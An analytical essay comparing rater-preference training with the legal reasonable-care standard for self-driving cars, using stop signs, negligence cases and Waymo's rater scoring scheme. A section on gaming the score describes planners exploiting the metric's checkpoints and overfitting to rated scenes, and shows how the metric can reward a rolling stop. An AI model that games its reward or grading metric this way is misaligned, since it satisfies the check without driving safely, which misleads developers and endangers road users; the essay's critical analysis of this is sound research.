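# Rater Preferences or Reasonable Care as the Standard for Autonomous Vehicles and Robots

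## Rater preferences and reasonable care

An autonomous vehicle is a car or truck whose software does some or all of the driving. Its developers need a standard of good driving, first to train the software and later to grade it, and they can choose between two. The first comes from machine learning, where engineers show people different ways of driving through the same scene, record which ones they prefer, and train the software to produce more of those. The second comes from accident law, which since the nineteenth century has compared what a person did with what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation. Makers of delivery and household robots face the same choice.

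Raters and courts both disapprove of collisions, so the two standards usually give the same result. They differ in some fairly ordinary situations, such as at a stop sign.

When a car approaches a four-way stop on a clear afternoon, with no other car, cyclist or pedestrian in sight, the traffic code still requires it to come to a complete stop before going. Reasonable care, the care a reasonable person would take in the same circumstances, depends on the risk, and so partly on how sure anyone can be that the junction is empty. What drivers actually do is a separate matter, and many slow to walking pace, look both ways and roll on. People's stated preferences may differ too. A passenger who is late for work may want the car to roll, while a parent who lives on the corner may not, and either might answer differently in a survey than from the back seat.

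A designer can adopt one of these answers while thinking it is another. Software that imitates recorded human driving will learn what drivers do, while software trained on ratings will learn what the raters liked. Both kinds of data reflect the traffic code and the law of negligence only to the extent that the drivers and raters happened to respect them.

### Turning judgements into a target

A rater preference is a person's judgement of which behaviour is better, given as a score or as a choice between options. Choices are popular because people find them easier, and they are often more reliable than numerical scores, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning. But somebody has to convert the choices into the numbers that a training algorithm needs.

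The usual conversion is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a hidden score r, called its reward, and assumes that the chance of a rater choosing A over B depends on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

For a car, the options are trajectories, the paths it could take as a function of time. Suppose 100 raters watch two videos of the empty junction, one in which the car stops fully and a second in which it rolls through at walking pace, and 70 prefer the roll. The formula reproduces that split if the roll's reward is 0.85 higher than the stop's, since 1 / (1 + exp(−0.85)) is about 0.70. In a third video, the car goes straight through at 20 miles an hour. If only five raters in 100 prefer this to the full stop, its reward is 2.94 below the stop's. The model then predicts that about 98 raters in 100 would prefer the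 second video to the third, although nobody has compared those two.

Only the differences between rewards are meaningful, because rewards of 0 and 0.85 predict the same choices as rewards of 100 and 100.85. A high reward therefore shows that raters preferred a manoeuvre to the alternatives they saw, not that it is safe or even acceptable. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls a reward model a proxy for this reason, and recommends judging it by how well it predicts new comparisons and by the behaviour it leads to.

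Real traffic scenes never repeat exactly, so engineers train a neural network, the reward model, to estimate r for scenes and trajectories that no one has rated. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a proposal for autonomous vehicles, annotators see two trajectories and pick the one with the more ethically appropriate sequence of actions. The network assigns a reward to each step of the drive and adds up the rewards. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the annotator's choice. If the network gives the rolling stop a 70% chance of being picked, the penalty is 0.36 when an annotator picks it and 1.20 when an annotator picks the full stop. Over many annotators, the average penalty is smallest when the predicted probabilities match the shares of annotators who pick each trajectory.

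*CHOP* (2026) applied this method to robot navigation. The learned reward agreed with the human choice in 83% of comparisons held back from training, which is respectable but still leaves disagreement in about one in six. The reward was then used to train the robot's steering.

That last stage completes a three-step recipe that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) sets out for language models. The developer starts with a model that can already do the task passably, then collects preferences and fits a reward model to them. In the third step, the first model generates attempts, the reward model scores each one, and the developer adjusts the first model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A driving model usually learns to drive passably by imitating human drivers. A shorter method, direct preference optimisation, drops the separate reward model and adjusts the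 driving model directly on the preferred and rejected trajectories. Both methods train the model towards a preference-derived target, which is an objective computed from human judgements.

This process does not preserve the 70–30 split. Rolling has the higher score, so a model that maximises reward will roll through the junction every time unless its trainers deliberately keep it close to its starting behaviour. The 30 raters who wanted a full stop narrow the gap between the scores but don't make the model stop. The reward model also can't distinguish between kinds of disagreement, because 70 people who always want to roll and 30 who never do produce the same score as 100 people who each want to roll 70% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states strongly that pooling comparisons from many evaluators doesn't recover a neutral human preference, only a score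 that reflects who was sampled and how the votes were combined. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

The preference labels are also less reliable than they look. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that preference data are not ground truth in the way that answers in a mathematics dataset are. People give their preferences under instructions, in a particular culture and often in a hurry, and they may reward confidence even when the confident answer is wrong. In driving, raters can also miss rare dangers. A video of a rolling stop nearly always ends well, and a rater who watches ten ordinary clips will probably never see the one where a child was standing behind a parked van at the junction. The rater can judge from those clips how smoothly the car drives, but not whether its driving carries a small probability of disaster.

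### Whose preferences

In this field, "human preference" can mean the preferences of at least four groups of people, who have quite different things to gain or lose.

Passengers feel the braking and lose time to delays. They also share the risk of a crash, though the car's body and airbags give them some protection. Crowd workers, who are paid for small online tasks, have no journey to finish. For *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) recruited 65 of them to say which of two simulated drives was more reasonable, and required each to have driven more than 20,000 miles in North America. Helou and colleagues acknowledge that comfort and speed are hard to judge from a simulation, which puts even experienced drivers at a disadvantage.

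Trained raters work from written instructions, as in the scheme Waymo uses to score proposed trajectories. Their judgements should be more consistent than a crowd's, but they partly reflect the preferences of whoever wrote the instructions. An owner who picks a driving mode, such as relaxed or assertive, instead expresses a general preference in advance about how their own car should drive. The owner gets all of the time saved, while other road users bear some of the added risk. If the system is only driver assistance, which a human must supervise, the owner at the wheel also remains legally responsible as the driver.

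Sometimes the rater is a model rather than a person. *VL-DPO* (2026) used a vision-language model to generate preference pairs, then tuned a driving model on them. Measured against human ratings, the tuned model scored about 12% higher than the original and 4% higher than a version that only imitated the best-rated human trajectory. In the example scene, the earlier versions drove conservatively, while the tuned one drove in a way described as "more efficient and human-like". That may well be an improvement, but one would also expect ratings to push a car in the same direction at a stop sign.

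The cyclist on the cross street is not in any of these groups, except by chance. A crowd worker may cycle to work, and a decent passenger will care about strangers, but the method doesn't guarantee that the people exposed to the risk have a say in the score, whereas negligence law starts with the risk to those people.

### Negligence and the reasonable person

Negligence is the most common claim in tort, the body of law under which injured people sue for compensation. Jaeger (2025) writes in *The Hand Formula’s Unequal Inputs* that the plaintiff, the person suing, must generally show that the defendant owed them a duty to take care, that the defendant breached that duty, that the plaintiff was injured, and that the breach caused the injury.

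Suppose the car rolls through the stop sign and hits a cyclist. Duty is easy to establish, because anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm generally owes others reasonable care, and a judge normally decides this point. A jury usually decides breach, which is whether rolling through was unreasonable. Causation depends on whether a full stop would have prevented the collision. If the cyclist came out of a hidden driveway and would have hit the car anyway, the claim may fail on causation even though the driving was bad. If the junction is empty, there is no injury to sue over, although a police officer could still write a ticket.

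The test of breach is objective, so it does not depend on what the particular defendant believed or intended. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of a free law casebook, reproduces a Wisconsin jury instruction that defines ordinary care as the care "which a reasonable person would use in similar circumstances". The chapter also includes *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks* (1856), an early source of the test, which shows that reasonable care does not guarantee against accidents. A water company's pipe fitting had worked for 25 years until an exceptionally severe frost forced it out and flooded a house. The company was not liable, because it had prepared for the frosts that a prudent person would expect from experience.

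An objective test is easier to apply to machines because it compares what the car did with what a careful person would have done, so nobody has to decide what, if anything, the software was thinking. It is harder to decide who should be liable for the result. Some plaintiffs avoid the comparison by suing under product liability, the law of defective goods. Britain has put its own human benchmark, the careful and competent driver, into a statute.

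### The Hand formula

"Reasonable" is vague, and in 1947 the American judge Learned Hand tried to define it in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a case in the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit. A barge called the Anna C had broken loose in New York harbour and struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the bargee, the man who should have been minding it, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving it unattended.

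Hand held that the owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge will break away, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Omitting a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. He thought it fair to require a bargee on board during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour where barges were constantly on the move.

The same arithmetic applies at the stop sign, here with invented figures. If a full stop takes three seconds and time is worth $20 an hour, B is about 1.7 cents. If rolling through adds a one-in-ten-million chance of an injury costing $500,000, P times L is 5 cents, which is more than B, so the car should stop. At a junction open enough to reduce the added chance to one in a hundred million, P times L is half a cent, which is less than B, so the car may roll through. The answer depends on a probability that nobody at the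 junction can measure, and a tenfold change in it is enough to reverse the result.

Courts sometimes have real figures. Jaeger describes a 1988 case in which a company complained that its bank examined only a sample of cheques for forged signatures. Examining every cheque would have cost the bank about $125,000 more a year and caught few if any additional forgeries, and the court held the sampling reasonable. Usually, though, jurors have to guess at B, P and L, if they think in those terms at all.

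Scholars have long disputed whether jurors think about negligence in terms of costs and benefits. Gilles (2001), in *On Determining Negligence*, noted that appellate opinions typically discuss negligence in those terms, while jury instructions typically mention only a reasonable person. Defenders of the Hand formula reply that jurors weigh costs against risks by instinct. Benjamin Zipursky, in *Sleight of Hand* (2007), accepts that expensive precautions are harder to demand and that bigger risks justify more precautions, but denies that the formula captures what due care means in American law. On a Kantian view, which treats each person as free and equal, imposing a significant risk on someone without their consent is wrong largely regardless of what it would have cost to avoid.

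Jaeger put the question to 1,046 American adults in five experiments. Each participant read a short case stating B, P and L in plain language and rated, from one to eight, how far they agreed that the defendant had been negligent. In one case, a farmer used a cheaper method that risked sending a landslide onto the neighbour's land. Participants judged defendants more negligent when the precaution was worth its cost, as Hand would predict. But their ratings also rose with the risk, especially with its probability, whether or not the precaution was worth its cost. This persisted even when they were told exactly what a cost-benefit analysis recommended. Participants read the cases alone, so the experiments don't show how evidence, argument or deliberation might affect their judgments. Still, the results suggest that the formula describes part of how ordinary people judge negligence but leaves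 out some of the weight they put on risk.

On the figures above, ten million rolling stops by a fleet of cars would save about $167,000 worth of time, one to three seconds at a time, spread across a great many passengers. The Hand formula, as usually taught, adds those savings together and weighs them against one person's broken pelvis, regardless of who gains and who is hurt. Emad Atiq, in *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* (2026), argues for a version that doesn't simply add everything up, partly because he thinks it fits important jury verdicts better. A manufacturer could apply the ordinary version correctly and still lose before a jury.

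If reasonable care is whatever a jury decides it is, then a jury is to some extent another panel of raters, which weakens the contrast drawn so far. But jurors answer a set question about care toward someone who was hurt, after both sides have presented evidence, while a rater with two video clips answers a looser one. Jurors have their own bias, because people tend to judge conduct more harshly once they know it ended badly, although in theory the outcome should make no difference. The larger difference between jurors and raters is that courts limit what jurors may decide, and the limit can be strict on traffic rules.

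### When breaking the code settles the matter

On the night of August 21, 1915, a couple named Martin were driving a buggy without lights toward Tarrytown, New York. They collided with an oncoming car on a curve, and the husband died. His widow sued the driver, Herzog, for failing to keep to his side of the road. New York law required lights on the buggy. The trial judge let the jurors decide whether to treat the missing lights as some evidence of carelessness, and they found for the widow.

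The New York Court of Appeals, in *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), held that the instruction was wrong. Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the unexcused omission of lights required by statute was more than evidence of negligence: "It is negligence in itself." The legislature had required the lights to protect other travellers, and "jurors have no dispensing power" to relax that duty. Under this doctrine, called negligence per se, breaking a safety statute without an excuse counts as a failure of reasonable care, with no further debate about what a reasonable person would have done.

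In the stop sign case, the doctrine makes most of the Hand formula's weighing unnecessary. The driver who rolled through and hit the cyclist usually can't argue that the junction looked empty and that saving three seconds was worth the risk, because the legislature has already made that judgement for everyone. It also doesn't help the driver that 70 out of 100 raters like the roll.

Breaking a safety statute doesn't always make someone liable. Cardozo separated negligence from causation: a person who drives without lights is liable only if the darkness contributed to the crash, and it might not have if street lamps made the buggy plainly visible. The statute must also be meant to protect the kind of person who was hurt. Open Casebook's *Negligence Per Se*, a collection of opinions for law students, includes a 1981 New York case about a woman who left her keys in the ignition outside a psychiatric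 centre. A patient drove the car away and died when it hit a tree. Leaving the keys broke a statute, but the court held that the statute was meant to deter theft and protect the public from unauthorised drivers, not to protect the drivers themselves. His family could still try to prove ordinary negligence. American jurisdictions also give violations different weight. In the District of Columbia, for instance, a violation creates a presumption of negligence that the violator can rebut.

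### What everybody does

If nearly everyone rolls through a certain stop sign, is it reasonable to do so? Lawyers call what people in an activity usually do "custom", and Learned Hand also wrote the leading opinion on it.

In March 1928 two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio weather forecasts would have led the tugs to take shelter, but the only receivers on board were the masters' own, and they weren't working. The tugs' owner pointed out that the trade had not generally adopted radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He granted that in most cases "reasonable prudence is in fact common prudence", but added that "strictly it is never its measure", because a whole trade may have been too slow to adopt a useful device. A working radio was cheap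 and gave great protection. Custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but not proof of it. Hand also noted that there was no settled custom, since some tugs had radios and others didn't, so his broadest statement, which is the part lawyers remember, went further than the case required.

Custom is weaker still when the customary act breaks the traffic code. In *Robinson v. District of Columbia* (1990), which Open Casebook also prints, a police van hit a woman who was crossing a Washington street between two marked crosswalks. She argued that pedestrians commonly crossed there, but the court refused to accept this as an excuse. A reasonable attempt to comply with the rule could have excused her, such as that of a driver in an earlier case whose brakes failed although he had done everything sensible to keep them in legal order. It was not enough that other people break the rule, or that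 a reasonable person might. The same reasoning applies to a driver who defends rolling through a stop by saying that everybody does it. The woman won a new hearing on a different ground, that a more careful van driver might still have avoided her.

Jurors may be more forgiving than the doctrine. In experiments with 210 people that Jaeger published in 2021, mock jurors who learned both how many people would take a precaution and whether it was worth its cost relied only on how many people would take it. So jurors may sympathize with a defendant who broke a rule that everyone breaks, if the judge leaves the question to them.

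### More than the code, and sometimes less

Obeying the code is not a full defence. Open Casebook explains that complying with a statute typically doesn't establish that someone was careful, because the common law sets its own minimum standard. In *Lifson v. City of Syracuse* (2011), included in the CALI chapter, a driver stopped at a stop sign, edged forward to see past parked cars, and turned left into low afternoon sun. He hit and killed a woman crossing where office workers often crossed, although there was no marked crosswalk. The jury cleared him after the judge instructed it on sudden emergencies, which lower the standard for someone who has no time to think. New York's highest court reversed, holding that the judge should not have given that instruction. The ruling did not establish that the driver was negligent, but his lawful stop did not settle the question. The case complements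 *Robinson*. A habit of crossing in the wrong place doesn't excuse the pedestrian, but a careful driver who can see people doing it has to allow for them.

In the other direction, reasonable care occasionally permits a breach of the code. The standard example is *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939). Anna Tedla and her brother John Bachek were walking along Sunrise Highway on Long Island on a dark December evening, wheeling junk in baby carriages. A New York statute required pedestrians on the roadway to keep left, facing traffic. They kept right because the Sunday traffic was very heavy in the other direction and light in theirs. A car going their way hit them, killing Bachek. The defense relied on *Martin v. Herzog* to argue that the pair had broken a safety statute and were therefore negligent and could recover nothing.

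The court disagreed, over two dissents. Judge Irving Lehman distinguished a safeguard such as lights on a buggy, which can't add to the danger, from a general rule of the road, which usually prevents accidents but may cause them in unusual conditions. He would not assume that the legislature wanted people to follow a general rule when doing so would put them in greater danger, though departing from it without good cause is still a fault. He also quoted an older legal encyclopedia, under which someone who follows a rule of the road too rigidly may be at fault if departing from it might have averted the injury. An autonomous car that stays in its lane and hits a fallen cyclist when the opposite lane is clear would be obeying the traffic code but might still be at fault. *Pedestrians on roadways* (New York State Senate, 2014), New York's current version of the walking rule, tells pedestrians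 to keep left "when practicable", words missing from the statute that Tedla broke.

A stop sign is a rule of the road, so in principle *Tedla* applies to it. A driver has a good reason not to stop if a truck with failed brakes is close behind. Ice might also be a good reason, but not always. In *Caristo v. Sanzone* (2001), which the *Lifson* court discussed, a driver slid down a hill past a stop sign and hit another car. The court refused to treat the ice as a sudden emergency because he had known about the freezing weather for at least two hours. At the empty junction on a clear afternoon, stopping takes three seconds and endangers nobody. The only reasons for rolling through are convenience and custom, and neither is the kind of excuse these courts accepted.

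## How Waymo's raters score driving

Waymo, the robotaxi company, has published the instructions its trained raters follow for one research dataset. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the dataset, which tests end-to-end driving, where a single model takes in camera images and produces a trajectory. Raters score each trajectory out of 10 and deduct points for faults, including breaking the law. They deduct two points for a rolling stop, for example. A court applying negligence per se would usually treat the same violation as a breach of the driver's duty of care, however minor it was.

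### Choosing the moment and the trajectories

The dataset contains 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long, of rare situations such as an animal on the road or a cyclist losing control. To estimate how rare these situations were, Xu and colleagues ran their filters over 6.4 million miles of driving. The filters kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the total.

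This selection probably excludes the stop-sign cases where raters seem most likely to disagree with the traffic code. The clips include complicated encounters at stop-sign junctions, but filters designed to discard ordinary driving would presumably discard an empty junction on a clear afternoon.

For each clip, labellers watch the whole video and decide what the right driving decision was. They pick the critical moment, the earliest frame where the event is visible to the cameras. They are instructed to choose a frame in which the recorded vehicle has already begun to respond, and to write down their reasons. The trajectories they rate start at that frame and last five seconds.

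A court can also consider what happened before the candidate trajectories begin. In *Caristo*, the icy-hill case, the driver's prior knowledge mattered. Under Waymo's scheme, a car that approaches a blind corner too fast and then brakes very well could still score well, because every candidate trajectory starts from the same excessive speed.

A motion-forecasting model generates up to 64 trajectories from the critical moment. Software sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and passes a varied selection, usually fewer than 12, to labellers, who choose three. They must consider at least one of the three appropriate, and the others should represent different and possibly worse decisions. Labellers can't rate the most careful option if the model never generates it.

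Raters then examine the three trajectories in a viewer that shows a map, the camera images and every other road user. They can step forward in time and compare each trajectory with what the other road users went on to do. This makes collisions easier to spot, but it can make precautions look unnecessary. If a car slows beside a parked van and no child runs out, the rater knows this and may mark the slowing as "overly conservative braking", one of the faults on the list. In a negligence case, a court considers what a reasonable driver would have done without that knowledge.

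### What a fault costs

Every trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters deduct two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency, such as hesitating or changing lanes for no reason. The deductions add up, and raters may take off more when a trajectory has several faults.

Under this scoring, a car that rolls smoothly through a stop sign scores 8 if the rater finds nothing else wrong. A car that stops as the traffic code requires, but brakes too sharply and then waits too long before pulling away, also scores 8. A passenger might well rate the two rides equally. In a negligence case, however, only the first car has broken a safety statute, and the second car's awkward driving would matter only if it endangered someone.

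Two major faults leave a trajectory with 6 points, the minimum that Xu and colleagues treat as safe and feasible. A car could therefore break a traffic law, react late and still pass. The published scheme also lists collisions and near misses under the same safety heading, with the same two-point deduction. The top-ranked trajectory never scores below 6, but many third-ranked trajectories do, so raters must sometimes deduct well over two points in total.

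Raters deduct two points for illegality regardless of how dangerous the violation is, so the deduction is the same at a busy junction as at a deserted one. They can add a safety deduction if a cyclist is crossing. Under the Hand formula, the difference between the two junctions would matter.

Like the court in *Tedla*, Xu and colleagues accept that the usual rule sometimes has to give way, for instance when a car must partly leave the road to avoid an emergency. A two-point deduction has the advantage of permitting this when the alternative is worse, but it also permits less justifiable trade-offs, in which smoothness or speed makes up for a violation. Other designs avoid these trade-offs by ranking the rules in a rulebook or by forbidding some violations outright.

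### The Rater Feedback Score

Raters can't score every trajectory a model might produce, so Waymo calculates a Rater Feedback Score by comparing each new trajectory with the three they have already scored.

The comparison uses the car's position at three seconds and at five seconds. Each rated trajectory has a rectangular tolerance zone around its position at those times. If the car starts at 11 metres per second (about 25 miles an hour) or faster, the three-second zone extends 4 metres forwards and backwards and 1 metre to each side. At five seconds the distances are 7.2 and 1.8 metres. Slower cars get smaller zones. Below 1.4 metres per second all the distances halve, and between the two speeds Waymo multiplies them by

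scale(v) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (v − 1.4) / 9.6

where v is the starting speed of the rated trajectory.

A new trajectory inside the zone receives the full mark s that raters gave the old one. Outside the zone, its score is

s × 0.1^(d − 1)

where d is the position error divided by the tolerance, using whichever of the lengthwise and sideways ratios is larger. This falls quickly. An error 40% larger than the tolerance cuts a 10 to about 4. Waymo averages the results for the two times and raises anything below 4 to 4.

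Because of that floor, very different trajectories can receive the same score. A model that turns right when all three rated trajectories turn left gets 4. A sensible trajectory that lies between the rated ones might also get 4, as might one that hits a wall.

The sources differ on which of the three ratings counts. Xu and colleagues take the highest score that any of the rated trajectories would give. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the web page for the public contest, uses the rating of the closest trajectory, as does *NTR* (2026), which presents a competing planner. At a stop sign, the two methods can give scores that differ by two points.

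### A rolling stop that scores 10

The following example applies the published formula and is not a finding of the paper. A car approaches a stop line at 2.5 metres per second, or about 5.6 miles an hour. That was the maximum speed for the rolling-stop feature that Tesla recalled in 2022. At that speed the scale is 0.557, so the lengthwise tolerances are about 2.2 metres at three seconds and 4.0 metres at five.

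Suppose raters gave 10 to a car that brakes steadily to a full stop over two seconds, stands still for one, and then accelerates at 1 metre per second squared. A second car slows to 1 metre per second, crosses the line without stopping, and accelerates at the same rate after three seconds. Both drive straight, so there is no sideways error.

| Time | Full stop | Slow roll | Gap | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
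| 3 seconds | 2.50 m | 3.75 m | 1.25 m | 2.23 m |
| 5 seconds | 4.50 m | 7.75 m | 3.25 m | 4.01 m |

The roll is inside both zones, so it can score the same 10 as the full stop. If the second car slows only to 1.4 metres per second, an ordinary walking pace, it is outside the first zone by two centimetres and the second by about a metre, and its score against the full stop is 7.65.

Now suppose the raters also gave the slow roll itself an 8 because it was illegal. Under the contest page's rule, a model that copies the slow roll exactly scores 8. Under the paper's rule, the model scores 10, because the slow roll also falls within the full stop's zone and the higher score counts. The points the raters deducted for the violation therefore don't affect the model's score.

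According to its contest page, Waymo sets a generous lengthwise tolerance because cameras leave some uncertainty about depth. That is a fair reason not to penalize a planner for being a few metres off. But whether a car stops completely at a stop sign depends on its speed, and the formula uses only positions.

### Planners trained on the score

Developers soon used the score for training as well as for grading. Poutine had the best score on the paper's 2025 leaderboard, at 7.986. UniPlan was the next best of the entries with detailed reports, at 7.779.

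Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) first trained their model, Poutine, to imitate 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's rare situations. They then used 479 rated scenes for reinforcement learning, with the Rater Feedback Score as the reward. This raised the test score only from 7.91 to 7.99, so nearly all of Poutine's score came from imitation, even though it is a preference-trained planner.

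AutoVLA, another entry, also used reinforcement learning, but its reward was closeness to the recorded trajectory, and it scored 7.556. Xu and colleagues attribute Poutine's larger gain from reinforcement learning mainly to training on the score the leaderboard uses. That is plausible, though the two systems also learned from different driving data.

Imitating recorded driving earns only a limited score under this metric. Rowe and colleagues report that the trajectory the recorded vehicle drove scores just 8.13 on the scenes with published ratings. Some of those vehicles had human drivers and others were driving themselves, so the figure doesn't measure human driving alone.

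Waymo held no formal contest in 2026 but kept the leaderboard open, according to its *Challenges* page, and scores have continued to rise slowly. *DriveMA* (2026) reached 8.079 in May. In October, Seo and Joa (2026) reported 8.135 in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* Their driving model writes out its reasoning before choosing a trajectory, and a small added controller, trained on 120 rated scenes, adjusts how strongly the reasoning affects that choice. The best planner now scores about the same as the recorded driving, although the two scores come from different scenes.

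A planner can score well without staying close to the recorded trajectory. Across 19 submissions, Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between the score and average distance error. WayNet had one of the smallest errors and one of the lower scores, while HMVLM had one of the larger errors and one of the higher scores. In the comparison table in *DriveMA*, FROST-Drive scored higher than Swin-Trajectory (7.856 against 7.543) despite a larger average error over five seconds (3.57 metres against 2.81). Xu and colleagues take the mild relationship as evidence that distance alone misses what matters in dangerous situations. Part of the mismatch between score and error must also come from the scoring formula, which ignores any error inside a tolerance zone.

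### Gaming the score, and other ways to grade

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, identify two ways a planner could exploit the score during training. It could behave oddly between the checks at three and five seconds, or learn to match whichever highly rated trajectory is easiest to imitate. They added checks at one, two and four seconds, and replaced the maximum with a weighted combination of all the ratings.

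The extra early checks would do little about the slow roll above, which stays within 25 centimetres of the full stop for the first two seconds. Lu and colleagues were trying to prevent implausible motion, and a rolling stop is plausible.

Their planner improved from about 7.7 to 8.2 on 100 scenes kept out of training. They also retrained an older planner, Curious-VLA, for comparison, and its results are more worrying. Its score rose by 1.33 points across the full set of rated scenes, most of which it had trained on, but by only 0.15 on the scenes held back. With fewer than 500 rated scenes available, a planner can improve a lot on those scenes without getting much better at driving the way raters like. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns more generally that training on rewards may overfit to a metric's thresholds.

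The supplement to *WOD-E2E* (2026) describes Waymo's test of whether its score agrees with simulated driving. A simulated car followed trajectories with known scores while other road users reacted to it. The score and the simulator's measures agreed on the best trajectory 82% of the time, compared with 51% for distance error. This is decent evidence that the ratings track collisions and progress. However, the measures the supplement names include leaving the road and driving the wrong way, but not failing to stop at a stop sign.

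Other developers have changed the reward or the grading scheme. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) trains on the Rater Feedback Score plus a term for distance error, which pulls the planner towards recorded driving and therefore towards custom, good or bad. *DriveReward* (2026) uses a model to predict a separate legality score. Adding that score and one other to a rule-based reward made several planners safer but slightly less efficient.

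*Drive My Way* (2026) fits the planner to individual drivers rather than to a common standard. Of the four drivers it studied, two preferred faster acceleration and two left larger gaps. Waymo applies the same deductions regardless of such differences, which is an advantage if the aim is a standard that other road users can rely on.

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş et al., 2026) uses fixed categories in place of deductions. A trajectory like the expert's earns 10, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed earns 7, and a reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the navigation instruction earns 4. Each of these three scores can drop by up to two points for discomfort. Leaving the road earns 1. A crash earns 0 however comfortable the ride, which seems a clear improvement on a scale with a minimum of 4.

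However, their scheme has no category for illegal driving. The wrong-speed examples are 20% faster or slower than the expert, whatever the speed limit. If the expert drives at 48 miles an hour in a 40 zone, a car doing 38 would match the slower example and lose three points, even though it is within the limit.

### What Waymo has said about its own cars

None of this shows how Waymo trains the cars that carry passengers. Waymo's licence for the dataset forbids using models trained on the data to operate a vehicle or help operate one, but that restriction applies to the people who download the data and doesn't show whether Waymo uses similar ratings internally.

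Waymo has described its own training in general terms. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three systems built around one foundation model. The Driver controls the car, the Simulator trains and tests the Driver, and the Critic evaluates its driving and looks for weaknesses. In an August blog post, Waymo (2026) added that traffic in its simulator reacts to the car, which the company considers essential for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and someone has to decide whether an illegal manoeuvre lowers that reward or is unavailable to the car. We can't tell from the research dataset which Waymo chose.

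Two other facts suggest that the deployed system differs from the benchmark. The benchmark is for end-to-end planners, but Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports the company's view that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. After training, Waymo also applies twelve acceptance criteria before it releases a safety-relevant software update, moves into a new area or introduces a new vehicle, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

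## Asking a crowd which driving is more reasonable

Waymo's raters deduct points for faults that the company has listed in advance. In 2021 Motional, another developer of autonomous vehicles, let its annotators decide for themselves which of two simulated drives was more reasonable. The dataset, the Reasonable Crowd, is probably the most direct attempt to measure reasonable driving by preference. Helou and colleagues, who built it, wanted to capture what society prefers and did not claim to measure negligence. But they chose the word "reasonable", which judges also use when they instruct juries, and this raises the question of how close the crowd's answers come to the legal standard.

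### What the crowd saw

Helou and colleagues built 92 traffic scenarios in a simulator and produced several trajectories through each, 576 in all. They made much of the driving bad on purpose because they wanted cases where the car has to trade one fault against another. Sixty-five annotators then compared 1,682 pairs of trajectories and made 40,560 judgements, or about 24 per pair.

The annotators worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They needed driving experience and more than 3,000 approved tasks, and they had to pass a test of easy comparisons.

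In 763 of the pairs, or 45%, more than nine in ten annotators made the same choice. In another 180 pairs the crowd was split 60–40 or closer, so it would be hard to call either trajectory the reasonable one.

### Fourteen rules in order

Helou and colleagues compared the crowd's choices with a rulebook of 14 driving rules with an order of priority, which experts had written without seeing those choices. Avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users comes first, followed by avoiding collisions with vehicles and staying on the drivable part of the road. Keeping clear of pedestrians, yielding and driving on the correct side come lower, and the speed limit and lane keeping are near the bottom.

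Each rule has a violation score, which is zero if the car obeys the rule and rises with the seriousness of the breach. For the speed limit, the score depends on how far over the limit the car goes and for how long. To rank two trajectories, software finds the most important rule that each one breaks. The trajectory that breaks the less important of these two rules ranks higher. If the rule is the same for both, the trajectory with the lower violation score for that rule ranks higher.

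Because the rules are ranked, any breach of a higher rule outweighs any breach of a lower one, regardless of their size. Suppose one car does 60 miles an hour in a 25 zone on an otherwise empty road, and a second keeps to the limit but drifts a few inches over the centre line. The rulebook ranks the speeding car higher, because driving on the correct side outranks the speed limit.

The rulebook doesn't rank some rules against each other. For example, it treats crowding a vehicle on the left as neither better nor worse than crowding one on the right, so it can't rank two trajectories if each does one of these. It left 118 pairs unranked. To rank them, Helou and colleagues used a decision tree, a short flowchart of questions learned from the crowd's choices.

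The rules also differ from the traffic code. Under the lane-keeping rule, crossing a lane line is always a violation, even when it is legal. Partly for this reason, only about 4% of the trajectories broke no rules.

Helou and colleagues compared the rulebook with models that learned from the crowd how much each violation mattered. Logistic regression multiplies each violation score by a learned weight and adds the results. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. The researchers tested these models on scenarios not used in training. They used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the crowd's choices into a score for each trajectory, and counted how often each method picked the trajectory with the higher score.

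| Method | All pairs | Crowd split 60–40 or closer | More than 90% of the crowd agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |

The median annotator agreed with the crowd's combined verdict 84.1% of the time, so the random forest did almost as well as a typical member of the crowd. The overall figures have margins of error of two to three percentage points, too wide to distinguish the rulebook's performance from that of logistic regression. Matching it that closely is a good result for a list that experts wrote without any data, and suggests that a fairly short set of rules covers most of what this crowd thought reasonable.

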